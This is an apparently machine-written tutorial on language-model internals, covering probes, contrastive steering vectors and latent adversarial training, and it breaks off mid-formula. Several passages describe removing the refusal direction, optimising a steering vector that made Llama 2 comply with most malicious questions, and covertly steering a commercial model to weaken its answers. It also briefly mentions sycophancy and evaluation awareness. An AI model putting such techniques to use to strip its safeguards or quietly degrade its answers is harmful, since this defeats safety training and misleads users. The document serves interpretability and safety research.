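# Steering Vectors, Latent Adversarial Training and Probes: Working with the Internal Activations of Language Models

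## Activations and three ways to use them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour from the outside, by wording the prompt well or by training the model on examples of good answers. Three other methods work directly on the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes in activations and outputs a score for some property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a weapon. A steering vector is a list of numbers that developers add to a running model's activations to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Latent adversarial training (LAT; "latent" here means internal) disturbs the activations during training to make the model fail, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The methods differ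 in maturity and in how much people should rely on them, but they share a picture of how a language model computes and an assumption about what its activations mean, which researchers still dispute.

### One prompt through a transformer

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the prompt "I hate you because". A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the four words here is one token. The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the token starts with. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 that Turner and colleagues used in several experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

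The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. Much later work describes this stage in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention part and a second part, the MLP (a small network of its own). Both take the current vectors as input and add their results to them, so that nothing gets overwritten. For a single token:

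$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

where $h_l$ is the token's vector as it enters layer $l$. The running total is the residual stream. It does no computing of its own; it is the channel through which the layers pass results to each other. An activation, in the sense that matters for all three methods, is the value of this stream for one token at one layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "because" holds little beyond the word itself. A few layers up, attention may have copied in information from the vectors for "hate" and "you", so the vector for "because" can also carry the information that the sentence is hostile. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then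 converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation, called a forward pass, again. Without intervention, the model in this example continued the text with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen."

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a thousand-token conversation produces about 96,000 vectors, and in large models each vector can have tens of thousands of numbers. Anyone who wants to read or change "the activations" therefore has to choose a layer and a set of token positions. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays for all later layers unless one of them removes it. If someone adds a vector at a middle layer, it reaches the later layers as if an earlier layer had added it.

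Individual numbers in the vector mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the numbers but not the model's behavior. So there is no particular reason to look for hostility in, say, the 412th number. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, which is why researchers talk about directions.

### Measuring along a direction

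The tool for this is the dot product. Given an activation $h$ and a direction $v$, multiply the matching entries and add up the results:

$$h \cdot v = h_1v_1 + h_2v_2 + \dots + h_dv_d = |h|\,|v|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If $v$ has length 1, the result is how far $h$ reaches along $v$. It is positive when the two point roughly the same way, zero at a right angle, and negative when they point apart. Take a model with two-number activations and let $h = (3, 4)$. Along $(1, 0)$ it reaches 3. Along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which happens to be exactly the way $h$ points, it reaches 5, its full length. Along $(-0.8, 0.6)$ it reaches 0. With 1,600 numbers the arithmetic is the same and there are simply more directions to ask about: *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as lying "more or less far along thousands of directions"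 at once.

Reading and steering turn out to be close relatives. Add $c$ times $v$ to the activation, with $v$ still of length 1, and

$$(h + cv)\cdot v = h\cdot v + c.$$

A probe that scores activations by their dot product with $v$ would give the steered activation a score exactly $c$ higher. For any other direction $w$, the score changes by $c\,(v\cdot w)$, so steering along $v$ leaves it unchanged only if $v$ and $w$ are at right angles.

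### The linear representation hypothesis

The arithmetic works for any direction, including a random one. That some directions *mean* something is a separate, empirical claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known early evidence comes from vectors for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the general form. A network represents each feature of its input (hostility, say, or being in French) as a direction $W_i$, and an activation is the weighted sum

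$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3 + \dots$$

in which $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later boiled this down in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) to two requirements, "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". Two concepts together give the sum of their vectors, and more of a concept gives a longer vector in the same direction. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The route from the raw text to "this is hostile" can be as convoluted as it likes.

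A space of 1,600 dimensions has only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, and a model that writes about everything presumably needs far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents extra features along directions that are *almost* at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks trained on artificial data do this when each feature is rarely active, but said they did not know how much of this carries over to real models. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of several others. This interference is the $v\cdot w$ term from above, and it is a reason to expect some side effects from steering.

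*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in at least two language models. The weak version is hard to refute but also hard to rely on, because finding one linear feature in one model guarantees little about other features or later models. The survey counted 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, against 2 in 2022. A substantial fraction of this literature simply assumes the hypothesis to justify probes or steering vectors.

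The survey credits Park and colleagues with a more useful distinction for those two methods, between the claim that a linear probe can *measure* a concept and the claim that adding a vector can *change* it. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable generalisation of the dot product connects the two, but only for the last layer, whereas Turner and colleagues expected steering to work best in the middle layers. A direction that works well for measuring a concept may therefore not work well for steering, so researchers need to test it for both.

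Neither method needs the strong version, however. A probe or steering vector only needs its own concept to be close enough to linear at the layer and in the model where it is used. Olah notes that even in the circular cases, a single fixed property such as Tuesday can still correspond to a direction, although the larger family it belongs to, the days of the week, forms a curve.

### Reading, steering and training

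This section uses three common terms from AI safety. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful output despite its safety training. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour, usually planted through the training data, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

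Jailbreaks and backdoors are a large part of the reason researchers work with a model's activations. Standard fine-tuning supervises only the model's outputs. According to Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, it struggles to make major changes to the model's underlying knowledge and capabilities, which can then resurface under a prompt the developers never tried. If that is right, monitoring or altering the activations might catch problems that training on outputs missed.

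A probe produces a score without changing the model's weights, activations or text. Any benefit depends on how the score is used, for example to block the answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer. A bad probe can miss things and raise false alarms, but it cannot by itself make the model perform worse.

Steering changes a model's activations during each forward pass for which someone switches it on, and leaves the weights unchanged. When Turner and colleagues added a vector computed from the prompts "Love" and "Hate", the model continued a hostile prompt with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", reversing its sentiment. Removing the vector restores the original model. However, steering can also disrupt the rest of the model's answer, because the vector acts on the same stream that carries everything else the answer depends on.

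Latent adversarial training changes the activations only during training. An optimisation procedure, called the "adversary", searches for a limited change to the activations that makes the model misbehave. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well under that change. The trained model has new weights, but using it requires no extra component or change to the activations. Casper and colleagues say explicitly that they do not expect attackers to have access to the activations. The changes stand in for jailbreaks, triggers and problems that nobody has anticipated, and the method's success depends on how well they represent them.

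The adversary's change is in effect a steering vector, computed for one training example and meant to cause bad behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) come close to making this connection in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They write that several groups had altered models' high-level behaviour by perturbing activations, but that they knew of no earlier work that trained models to withstand such perturbations.

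In practice, steering and training overlap. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and includes methods that build a steering effect into the weights. One example uses a direction for honesty to guide the training of a small add-on to the model. All of these methods need access to the model's internals. The developer has that access, as does anyone working with a model whose weights are public, but a customer who only sends text to a company's server does not.

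### Where the methods came from

Probes are the oldest of the three. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-classification networks and measured how well it could predict the image's category from that layer alone. They compared the probes to thermometers and made sure that the measurement did not influence the model. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth. A deep layer cannot hold more information about the image than the pixels do, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

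A smaller experiment in the same paper used a network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network had any training, passing the images through its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe shows that information is available at some layer, but not that the model learned to put it there or uses it.

Steering was used earlier in image generation, where by 2016 researchers could add a smile to a face by shifting activations along a direction. For language models, a 2020 system used a classifier's output to push activations towards a desired attribute, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted "steering vectors" by running a separate optimisation for each one. Turner and colleagues' activation addition needs no optimisation and only two prompts, subtracting the activations on one from those on the other. They conjectured that this could have an advantage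 over better prompting. If nothing in the training data was both eloquent and mathematical, perhaps no prompt will elicit eloquent mathematics, but activations for the two qualities might still combine. Their experiments on sentiment, topic and toxicity do not settle whether this is true.

Later in 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider area its name. It proposed studying representations rather than single neurons or circuits, and divided the work into reading and control, so that a direction found through reading could then be used for control. In that paper, "LAT" stands for linear artificial tomography, a procedure for finding directions that is unrelated to latent adversarial training.

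Latent adversarial training also began with images, and by 2018 a group had tried it on the large ImageNet dataset. Text was harder because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount. Several groups therefore perturbed the word embeddings, which are continuous. In March 2024, Casper and colleagues moved the attack deeper, into the residual stream of transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. They chose the perturbations to make the model do badly on its training task. That July, Sheshadri and colleagues instead chose perturbations to produce a specific harmful behaviour.

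## Computing a steering vector from contrasting prompts

The vector that made GPT-2-XL continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love was computed from two one-word prompts, and most later methods repeat the same steps with more data. Researchers pick a behaviour and write contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in that behaviour and as little else as possible. They run both texts of each pair through the model, record the activations at one layer and one token, subtract one side from the other and average the results. Most of the difficulty is in writing the texts, because the vector picks up everything that differs consistently between the two sides, intended or not.

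### One pair of prompts

Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, takes a prompt $p_+$ with the wanted property and a prompt $p_-$ with the opposite one. The user pads the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. The model then processes each prompt separately, and the software records the residual stream at every token position $t$ as it enters layer $l$. The steering vector is the difference:

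$$v_t = h_{l,t}(p_+) - h_{l,t}(p_-)$$

Strictly speaking, the steering vector is a short row of vectors, one per token position. It is quick to compute, and Turner and colleagues found most of their example pairs within minutes.

The subtraction matters because the activation for "Love" holds much more than affection, such as the fact that the prompt is a single English word. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" removes what the two words share and leaves more of the contrast in sentiment. When Turner and colleagues paired "Love" with a blank prompt instead, the model went on producing insults. But a blank prompt was enough for the topic of weddings. When they subtracted the activation for a space from the one for "weddings", over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

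A single pair of prompts is not enough to separate the intended contrast from accidental differences in wording. The vector from one pair was meant to make the model scream after the word "goose", but it made the model produce gibberish.

### Averaging over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited under the name Rimsky), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds, built from multiple-choice questions. In one question on corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change, the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and asked whether it consents. Option (A) is to consent and option (B) is to decline. Both texts in the pair contain the whole question and both options, but one ends with the letter A and the other with the letter B, so they differ by a single token. The software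 records the activation at that letter.

For $N$ pairs, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

where $h_i^+$ is the activation on the side of pair $i$ that shows the behaviour and $h_i^-$ the activation on the other side. This is the difference in means. The two forms are equal because the order of adding and subtracting makes no difference. Pairing therefore plays no part in the arithmetic itself. It only ensures that both averages cover the same questions. If the positive texts were mostly about money and the negative ones mostly about cooking, the vector would point partly from cooking to money.

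To see what averaging achieves, split each pair's difference into three parts:

$$h_i^+ - h_i^- = s + b + e_i$$

Here $s$ is the part of the difference due to the behaviour, $b$ is the part due to anything else that differs in the same way in every pair, and $e_i$ is the part peculiar to pair $i$. This assumes that the model combines these parts by addition, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes. Subtraction has already removed whatever the two sides of a pair have in common, such as the topic of the question. If the $e_i$ are independent and centred on zero, the typical size of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with 400 pairs it is a twentieth of what it is with one. Averaging does not shrink $b$, so adding more pairs of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of $s + b$. Bringing that estimate closer to $s$ requires pairs with fewer consistent differences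 besides the behaviour.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, each of a model's activations consists of three numbers. The first tracks corrigibility, the second tracks the answer letter (higher for A), and the third tracks the topic of the question. The corrigible answer is A in pairs 1 and 2 and B in pair 3.

| Pair | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | Difference | Cosine similarity with the mean difference |
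|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (4, 3, 0) | 0.92 |
| 2 | (6, 5, 8) | (1, 2, 7) | (5, 3, 1) | 0.94 |
| 3 | (4, 1, 4) | (1, 4, 5) | (3, −3, −1) | 0.50 |
| Mean | (5, 3.33, 4.67) | (1, 2.33, 4.67) | (4, 1, 0) | |

The steering vector is (4, 1, 0). Cosine similarity is the $\cos\theta$ from the dot-product formula, that is, the dot product divided by both lengths. For pair 1 it is

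$$\frac{4\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0}{5 \times \sqrt{17}} = \frac{19}{20.6} = 0.92.$$

The topic value ranges from 2 to 8 across these texts but contributes nothing to the vector, because subtraction removes most of it and the remaining +1 and −1 cancel in the average. Corrigibility remains in the vector at its average strength of 4. The answer letter does not fully cancel, because A was the corrigible answer in two out of three pairs. Steering with this vector will therefore push the model towards corrigibility and slightly towards answering A.

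If we add a fourth pair in which the corrigible answer is B, with a difference of (4, −3, 0), the mean becomes (4, 0, 0) and the letter's contribution cancels out. It therefore helps to match the behaviour with each letter equally often.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the average of these cosine similarities, which it calls directional agreement, to predict how reliably a vector will steer. In the example, directional agreement is 0.79 with three pairs and 0.78 with four, so removing the confound hardly changes it. High agreement means that the pairs share some difference, but that difference may not be the behaviour.

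### Confounds in real vectors

Answer letters also cause problems outside toy examples. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested vectors built from multiple-choice questions and found that steering often worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter, which was B for a corrigibility dataset and A for one on self-awareness. In some datasets, such spurious factors explained a large share of the variation in how well steering worked across examples. In others, most of the variation remained unexplained, so balancing the letters would not have removed all of it.

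A steering vector can even target the position of an answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) grouped activations by the answer position they predicted and subtracted one group's average from the other's. This formula is the same as for corrigibility and does not distinguish behaviours from formatting habits.

Other confounds are harder to remove by shuffling. In the slang question, the corrigible option begins with "Yes" and the other with "No". If most questions in a dataset follow that pattern, the vector will also represent agreement in general, even if the answer letters are balanced. Removing this confound would require questions to which the corrigible answer is "No".

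### Letters or free text

A pair that differs by one token is as closely matched as possible, but the activation at a letter is only useful if the model has connected the letter with the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the model continue writing after the letter. It typically justified the answer, which they took as support for the format. In one of their examples, however, the continuation refers to "the choice you have made", as if the user had picked the letter.

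Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* and got a different result. In their example from the wealth-seeking data for Llama 2, two people have found buried gold, and option (A) is to keep it without telling anyone. When Cao and colleagues appended (A) to the prompt and added the wealth-seeking steering vector, the model went on to advise against keeping the gold. They saw this mismatch between the chosen option and the continuation especially when the option was unethical, and in nearly every training example for harmful requests.

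Both observations are probably right. The letter seems to trigger behaviours that the model would readily adopt, but when safety training works against the behaviour, the activation may represent little more than the presence of an A in the text. This is a problem because safety researchers most want vectors for undesirable behaviours.

One alternative is to use complete written answers. These show the behaviour itself, but they also differ in length, vocabulary and tone, all of which can end up in $b$. A second alternative is to keep the answer the same and vary the instructions. To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one set of prompts and a dishonest person in the other, then followed both instructions with the same statement. They recorded activations at identical tokens in both sets, so no letter could confound the comparison.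 But the vector may then partly represent having received a certain instruction.

Even for a fixed behaviour, the steering vector depends on how the prompts are worded. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt and found that the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. A term like "the corrigibility vector" is therefore shorthand for the vector that a particular set of prompts produced.

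### Which token, which layer, how many pairs

The last token before the model's answer is a natural place to record activations, since the model predicts the next word from there. Zou and colleagues use it by default for concepts, but they also tried the token that names the concept, such as "happiness" in a prompt about how happy a scenario is. They tested the directions from both tokens on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by using them to judge which of two scenarios was happier. Adding a misleading hint to the prompt lowered accuracy from 79% to 68% with the last token, but only from 77% to 75% with the concept token. This test involved reading activations rather than steering, but it suggests that activations at the last token also contain information that a steering vector should leave out, such as the user's apparent opinion.

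*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also extracts its vectors just before the answer, so the recording excludes the answer token. It fixes the vector and its strength, then tests them on different ways of encoding the answers. A vector that represented only an answer letter should fail this test.

People mostly choose the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues added each vector at every layer in turn, with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. As a preliminary check that takes less compute, they plotted the recorded activations in two dimensions. The activations always separate by answer letter, and they should also separate by behaviour if the dataset captures it. Separation by behaviour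 appeared about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal it appeared abruptly, with none visible at layer 9 and a clear separation at layer 10.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the best layer in the sweep, which used a fixed multiplier, might not be the best one overall. Activations generally get longer from layer to layer, and they did not search over different multipliers at each layer.

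An experiment by Turner and colleagues suggests why very early layers are poor sources of steering vectors. They tested whether the vector from "Anger" minus "Calm" was just the difference between the two words' embeddings, in which case steering would amount to adding an extra word to the prompt. They took the difference at several depths and added it at layer 20 each time. The difference between the raw embeddings had at most a very small effect. The difference from just before layer 2 made the text noticeably angrier, but erratically, and the one from layer 20 worked best. The layers between the embeddings and layer 20 evidently produce much of the useful direction.

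A steering vector can be added at a different layer from the one it was extracted from. Panickssery and colleagues found that a vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

They used between 290 pairs (for corrigibility) and 1,000 (for hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each vector took less than five minutes to compute on one graphics processor. By the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule, going from 290 to 1,000 pairs cuts the random part of the error by slightly less than half. The larger set is hardly worthwhile if its pairs are less carefully matched.

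### Principal components instead of an average

Zou and colleagues typically use far fewer pairs, between 5 and 128, and a different last step. They scale each difference to length 1, so that no single pair dominates, and then apply principal component analysis (PCA). They use the first principal component, the direction along which the scaled differences vary most, as the direction for the concept.

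The two methods solve different problems. Writing $d_i$ for the difference in pair $i$, the difference in means is the vector that lies closest to all the differences at once, while PCA finds the direction of length 1 along which they spread out furthest:

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \arg\min_v \sum_i |d_i - v|^2 \qquad\qquad v_{\text{PCA}} = \arg\max_{|v|=1} \sum_i \left((d_i - \bar d)\cdot v\right)^2$$

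PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which here is $\bar d$, the same average difference that the difference-in-means method uses as its steering vector. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, this subtraction would leave nothing for PCA to find. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares the methods in this idealised case and shows that the difference in means recovers the true vector exactly, while the alternatives often do not.

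For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by flipping the sign of every second difference, which brings the average close to zero and makes the shared direction the main source of variation. For concepts, they can often pair texts at random, without labels, so the signs are already mixed. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers both a plain version that applies PCA directly to the differences and a centred version that first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations. This subtraction leaves half the difference and its negative, which always average to zero.

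On the three pairs from the table, the choice of method makes a large difference. Scaled to length 1, the difference in means is (0.97, 0.24, 0), which is mostly corrigibility. Plain PCA gives (0.24, 0.94, 0.24), which is mostly the answer letter, because subtracting the average has removed the corrigibility that the pairs share. The centred version gives (0.87, 0.49, 0.08), which is mostly corrigibility but has twice as much of the letter as the difference in means. PCA squares each contribution, so the letter's +3 and −3 add up instead of cancelling as they would in an average. With balanced letters, PCA returns roughly whichever varies more, the behaviour or the letter, while the difference in means removes the letter however large it is.

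PCA also leaves the sign of the vector undetermined, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative activations onto $v$ and reverses it if the positive ones score lower. PCA doesn't give $v$ a meaningful length either, whereas a difference in means has one, because adding that difference once moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one.

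With clean contrasts, the choice between the difference in means and PCA may matter less than the toy example suggests. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work on sentiment in which the two methods gave similar vectors. PCA's main attraction is that it can find a direction without labels, which helps when nobody can say in advance which texts have more of the concept. When labels are available, the difference in means is simpler and, by the toy example's arithmetic, safer.

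### Having a model write the prompts

Writing hundreds of matched pairs by hand is slow, and Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate their questions on hallucination and refusal. Newer pipelines automate the whole process. Their best-known use is for persona vectors, a term from 2025 for steering vectors that represent character traits. In the pipeline that *PERSONA* (2026) describes, a language model turns a description of a trait into system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that elicit the trait, system prompts that suppress it, questions that might reveal it, and a rubric for scoring the answers. The pipeline then computes the vector from the difference in activations between the two kinds of system prompt.

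A steering vector might depend on which model wrote the prompts. *PERSONA* tested this by having several models write them and applying the resulting vectors to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Performance on a personality benchmark held up across model families and sizes, so a small open model is enough to write the prompts. However, this result does not rule out a shared confound, because different models may write similar prompts. If they all describe an evil character in melodramatic terms, the vector will partly represent melodrama as well as evil.

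*AutoLexSteer* (2026) addresses matching more directly, for the narrow task of steering a model from one word to another. To contrast "bank" with "treasury", it generates a list of clues for each word. Both lists include clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", and each also includes clues that fit only its own word, such as "teller" for "bank" or "bonds" for "treasury". The shared clues should cancel in the subtraction, leaving only what distinguishes the words. A trait like honesty has no such clear list of clues, so the same control is harder to get.

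### Optimising the vector directly

Every procedure so far computes a vector from the activations that given texts produce, without testing during the computation whether adding the vector changes what the model writes. Wehner and colleagues call this family input reading and distinguish it from output optimisation, which searches for a vector that makes the model produce the desired output. The search uses gradient descent, the same method that trains the models. It starts from some vector, calculates how a small change to each of its numbers would affect a score, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed.

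Cao and colleagues turned to this after their experience with the buried gold. Their data consist of a question $q$, a complete response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour, and a complete response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. Let $\pi_v(r \mid q)$ be the probability of response $r$ when the model runs with $v$ added at one layer, and $\pi_0(r \mid q)$ the probability without it. The procedure, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), minimises

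$$-\log \sigma\left( d\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(r_T \mid q)}{\pi_0(r_T \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{dv}(r_O \mid q)}{\pi_0(r_O \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over the data. The first fraction measures how much the vector raises the probability of the target response, and the second does the same for the opposite response. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may drift from the original. At each step the software sets $d$ to 1 or −1 at random. When it is −1, the model runs with the vector subtracted, and the opposite response has to gain. The aim is a single vector that works in both directions.

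The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so a vector can lower it even while making the target response less likely, as long as the probability of the opposite response falls more. Still, the objective addresses the problem with letters, because it scores whole responses by the probabilities the model gives them. When Cao and colleagues used their vector to make Llama 2 comply with malicious questions, the model complied with 73% of them, compared with none under the contrastive vector.

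Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared BiPO with two other objectives in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. The simplest of the three is ordinary language modelling. A model writes example responses that contain the desired concept, and gradient descent finds the vector that makes those responses as probable as possible, token by token. The other objective is their own, reference-free preference steering (RePS). They argue that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the original. For example, a user may want an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, which an unsteered model is extremely unlikely to write.

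RePS therefore drops the comparison with $\pi_0$ from the fractions. For a prompt $x$, an ordinary response $y$ and a response $y^c$ that contains the concept, it tries to make

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log \pi_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_v(y \mid x)$$

as large as possible. Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ keeps long responses from counting for more. The weight $\beta^+$ is the gap between the unsteered model's log-probabilities for $y$ and $y^c$, with a minimum of 1, so the stranger the desired response, the harder the optimisation pushes for it. A second term trains suppression. Instead of subtracting the vector, it removes whatever part of the activation already points along it, and rewards the ordinary response.

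Wu and colleagues tested the objectives on AxBench, a benchmark in which the model has to work a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its answers. Scores run from 0 to 2. On one set of concepts for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, difference in means scored 0.32, BiPO 0.22, language modelling 0.79 and RePS 0.89, while simply prompting the model scored 1.08. The comparison somewhat favours the trained objectives, because each was tuned with a 72-run search for good settings while the score for difference in means came from an earlier paper. Even so, language modelling and RePS lead difference in means by a wide margin. BiPO scored below difference in means here but clearly beat it in Cao and colleagues' own tests on personas, so the best objective evidently depends on what the vector has to do.

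Optimisation can also work from a single example. The vectors that Subramani and colleagues optimised in 2022 each made a model reproduce one specific sentence. More recently, researchers have looked for vectors that also work on other inputs. This would be especially useful where nobody can write contrast pairs, for instance if a model misbehaves only on inputs that its developers have not found. With one example, however, nothing averages out, so the result depends heavily on which example is used. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026), on models that process both images and text, makes choosing the example a separate step. The method picks an example near the edge of what the model knows, where its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and optimises the vector on that example alone. The resulting vector consistently improved results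 on inputs not used in the optimisation.

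## Applying a steering vector to a running model

Applying a steering vector takes a few lines of code, which attach a small function called a hook to one of the model's layers. After the layer processes a token, the hook replaces the activation $h$ with a changed activation $h'$, which the next layer takes as input. Wehner and colleagues call the rule that turns $h$ into $h'$ the steering function. Developers have to choose this rule, the tokens and layers it applies to, and how strongly to steer, and bad choices can make the model produce nonsense even when the vector is good.

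### Adding, removing and clamping

The simplest rule is addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation away from the concept. Every token gets the same push, whatever its activation already contains.

The other rules take the current activation into account. Let $u$ be the steering vector rescaled to length 1, so that $h \cdot u$ is how far the activation reaches along it. Removal subtracts exactly that much:

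$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

The result is at a right angle to $u$, so a probe that reads along $u$ would score it zero. Clamping sets the component along $u$ to a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - h\cdot u)\,u$$

Removal is therefore clamping with $c = 0$. Conditional steering adds the vector only when a detector fires:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d(x)\, v$$

where $d(x)$ is 1 if the detector flags the input $x$ and 0 if it does not. The detector can be a probe on the same model's activations.

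Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for sentiment (positive means pleasant) and the second for everything else. A hostile token has activation (−3, 4), and a mildly pleasant token has activation (1, 2).

| Rule | Hostile token (−3, 4) | Pleasant token (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add (4, 0) | (1, 4) | (5, 2) |
| Remove sentiment | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Clamp sentiment to 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 2) |
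| Add (4, 0) only if sentiment is below 0 | (1, 4) | (1, 2) |

Addition preserves the gap between the two tokens but pushes the pleasant one to 5, which may be more than the model ever produces by itself. Clamping avoids this overshoot, but it makes every token equally cheerful. Removal only takes away what the direction carried, so it doesn't make a hostile text friendly. If ordinary text averages 2 along the direction, zero is below neutral, and removing the component makes the model's output unusually gloomy. Later layers can write the sentiment back into the residual stream, so people who want a direction gone usually remove it at many layers.

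Removing a direction from a model's activations became widely known after Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that whether chat models refuse harmful requests depends heavily on a single direction.

Conditional steering leaves most inputs alone, which limits side effects to the inputs that the detector flags, correctly or not. Anthropic planned something similar for a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company intended to make the model less useful for developing frontier AI without telling the user, by methods such as rewriting the prompt or adding steering vectors. After an outcry, it reversed this within 48 hours, and requests that trigger the classifiers now go visibly to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, acknowledges the earlier description in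 its changelog, dated 11 June. The secrecy was possible because steered answers carry no label, so a user who gets a mediocre reply can't tell whether someone weakened it or the model simply did badly.

### How hard to push

The invented continuations below show how a model's completion of "The hotel room was" usually changes as the strength of a positive-sentiment vector increases.

| Steering strength | Continuation |
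|---|---|
| None | cold, and the shower did not work. |
| Small | cold, and the shower did not work very well. |
| Suitable | small but charming, and the staff made us feel at home. |
| Excessive | lovely lovely and so love wonderful the lovely love |

In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, weak steering had negligible effects and strong steering made the model incoherent. The researchers tuned the strength by hand and used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 returned empty responses at some combinations of strength and layer. The number of steered layers also matters. When *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) steered all 64 layers of a model, the text became incoherent, so the main experiment steered only some of them.

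*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes such breakdowns to distribution shift, meaning here that a large push moves the activations away from anything the later layers met in training. Geometry gives a sense of how fast this happens. Transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it, so a long steering vector crowds out everything else. If the added vector is at a right angle to the activation and $r$ times as long, the original content shrinks to

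$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

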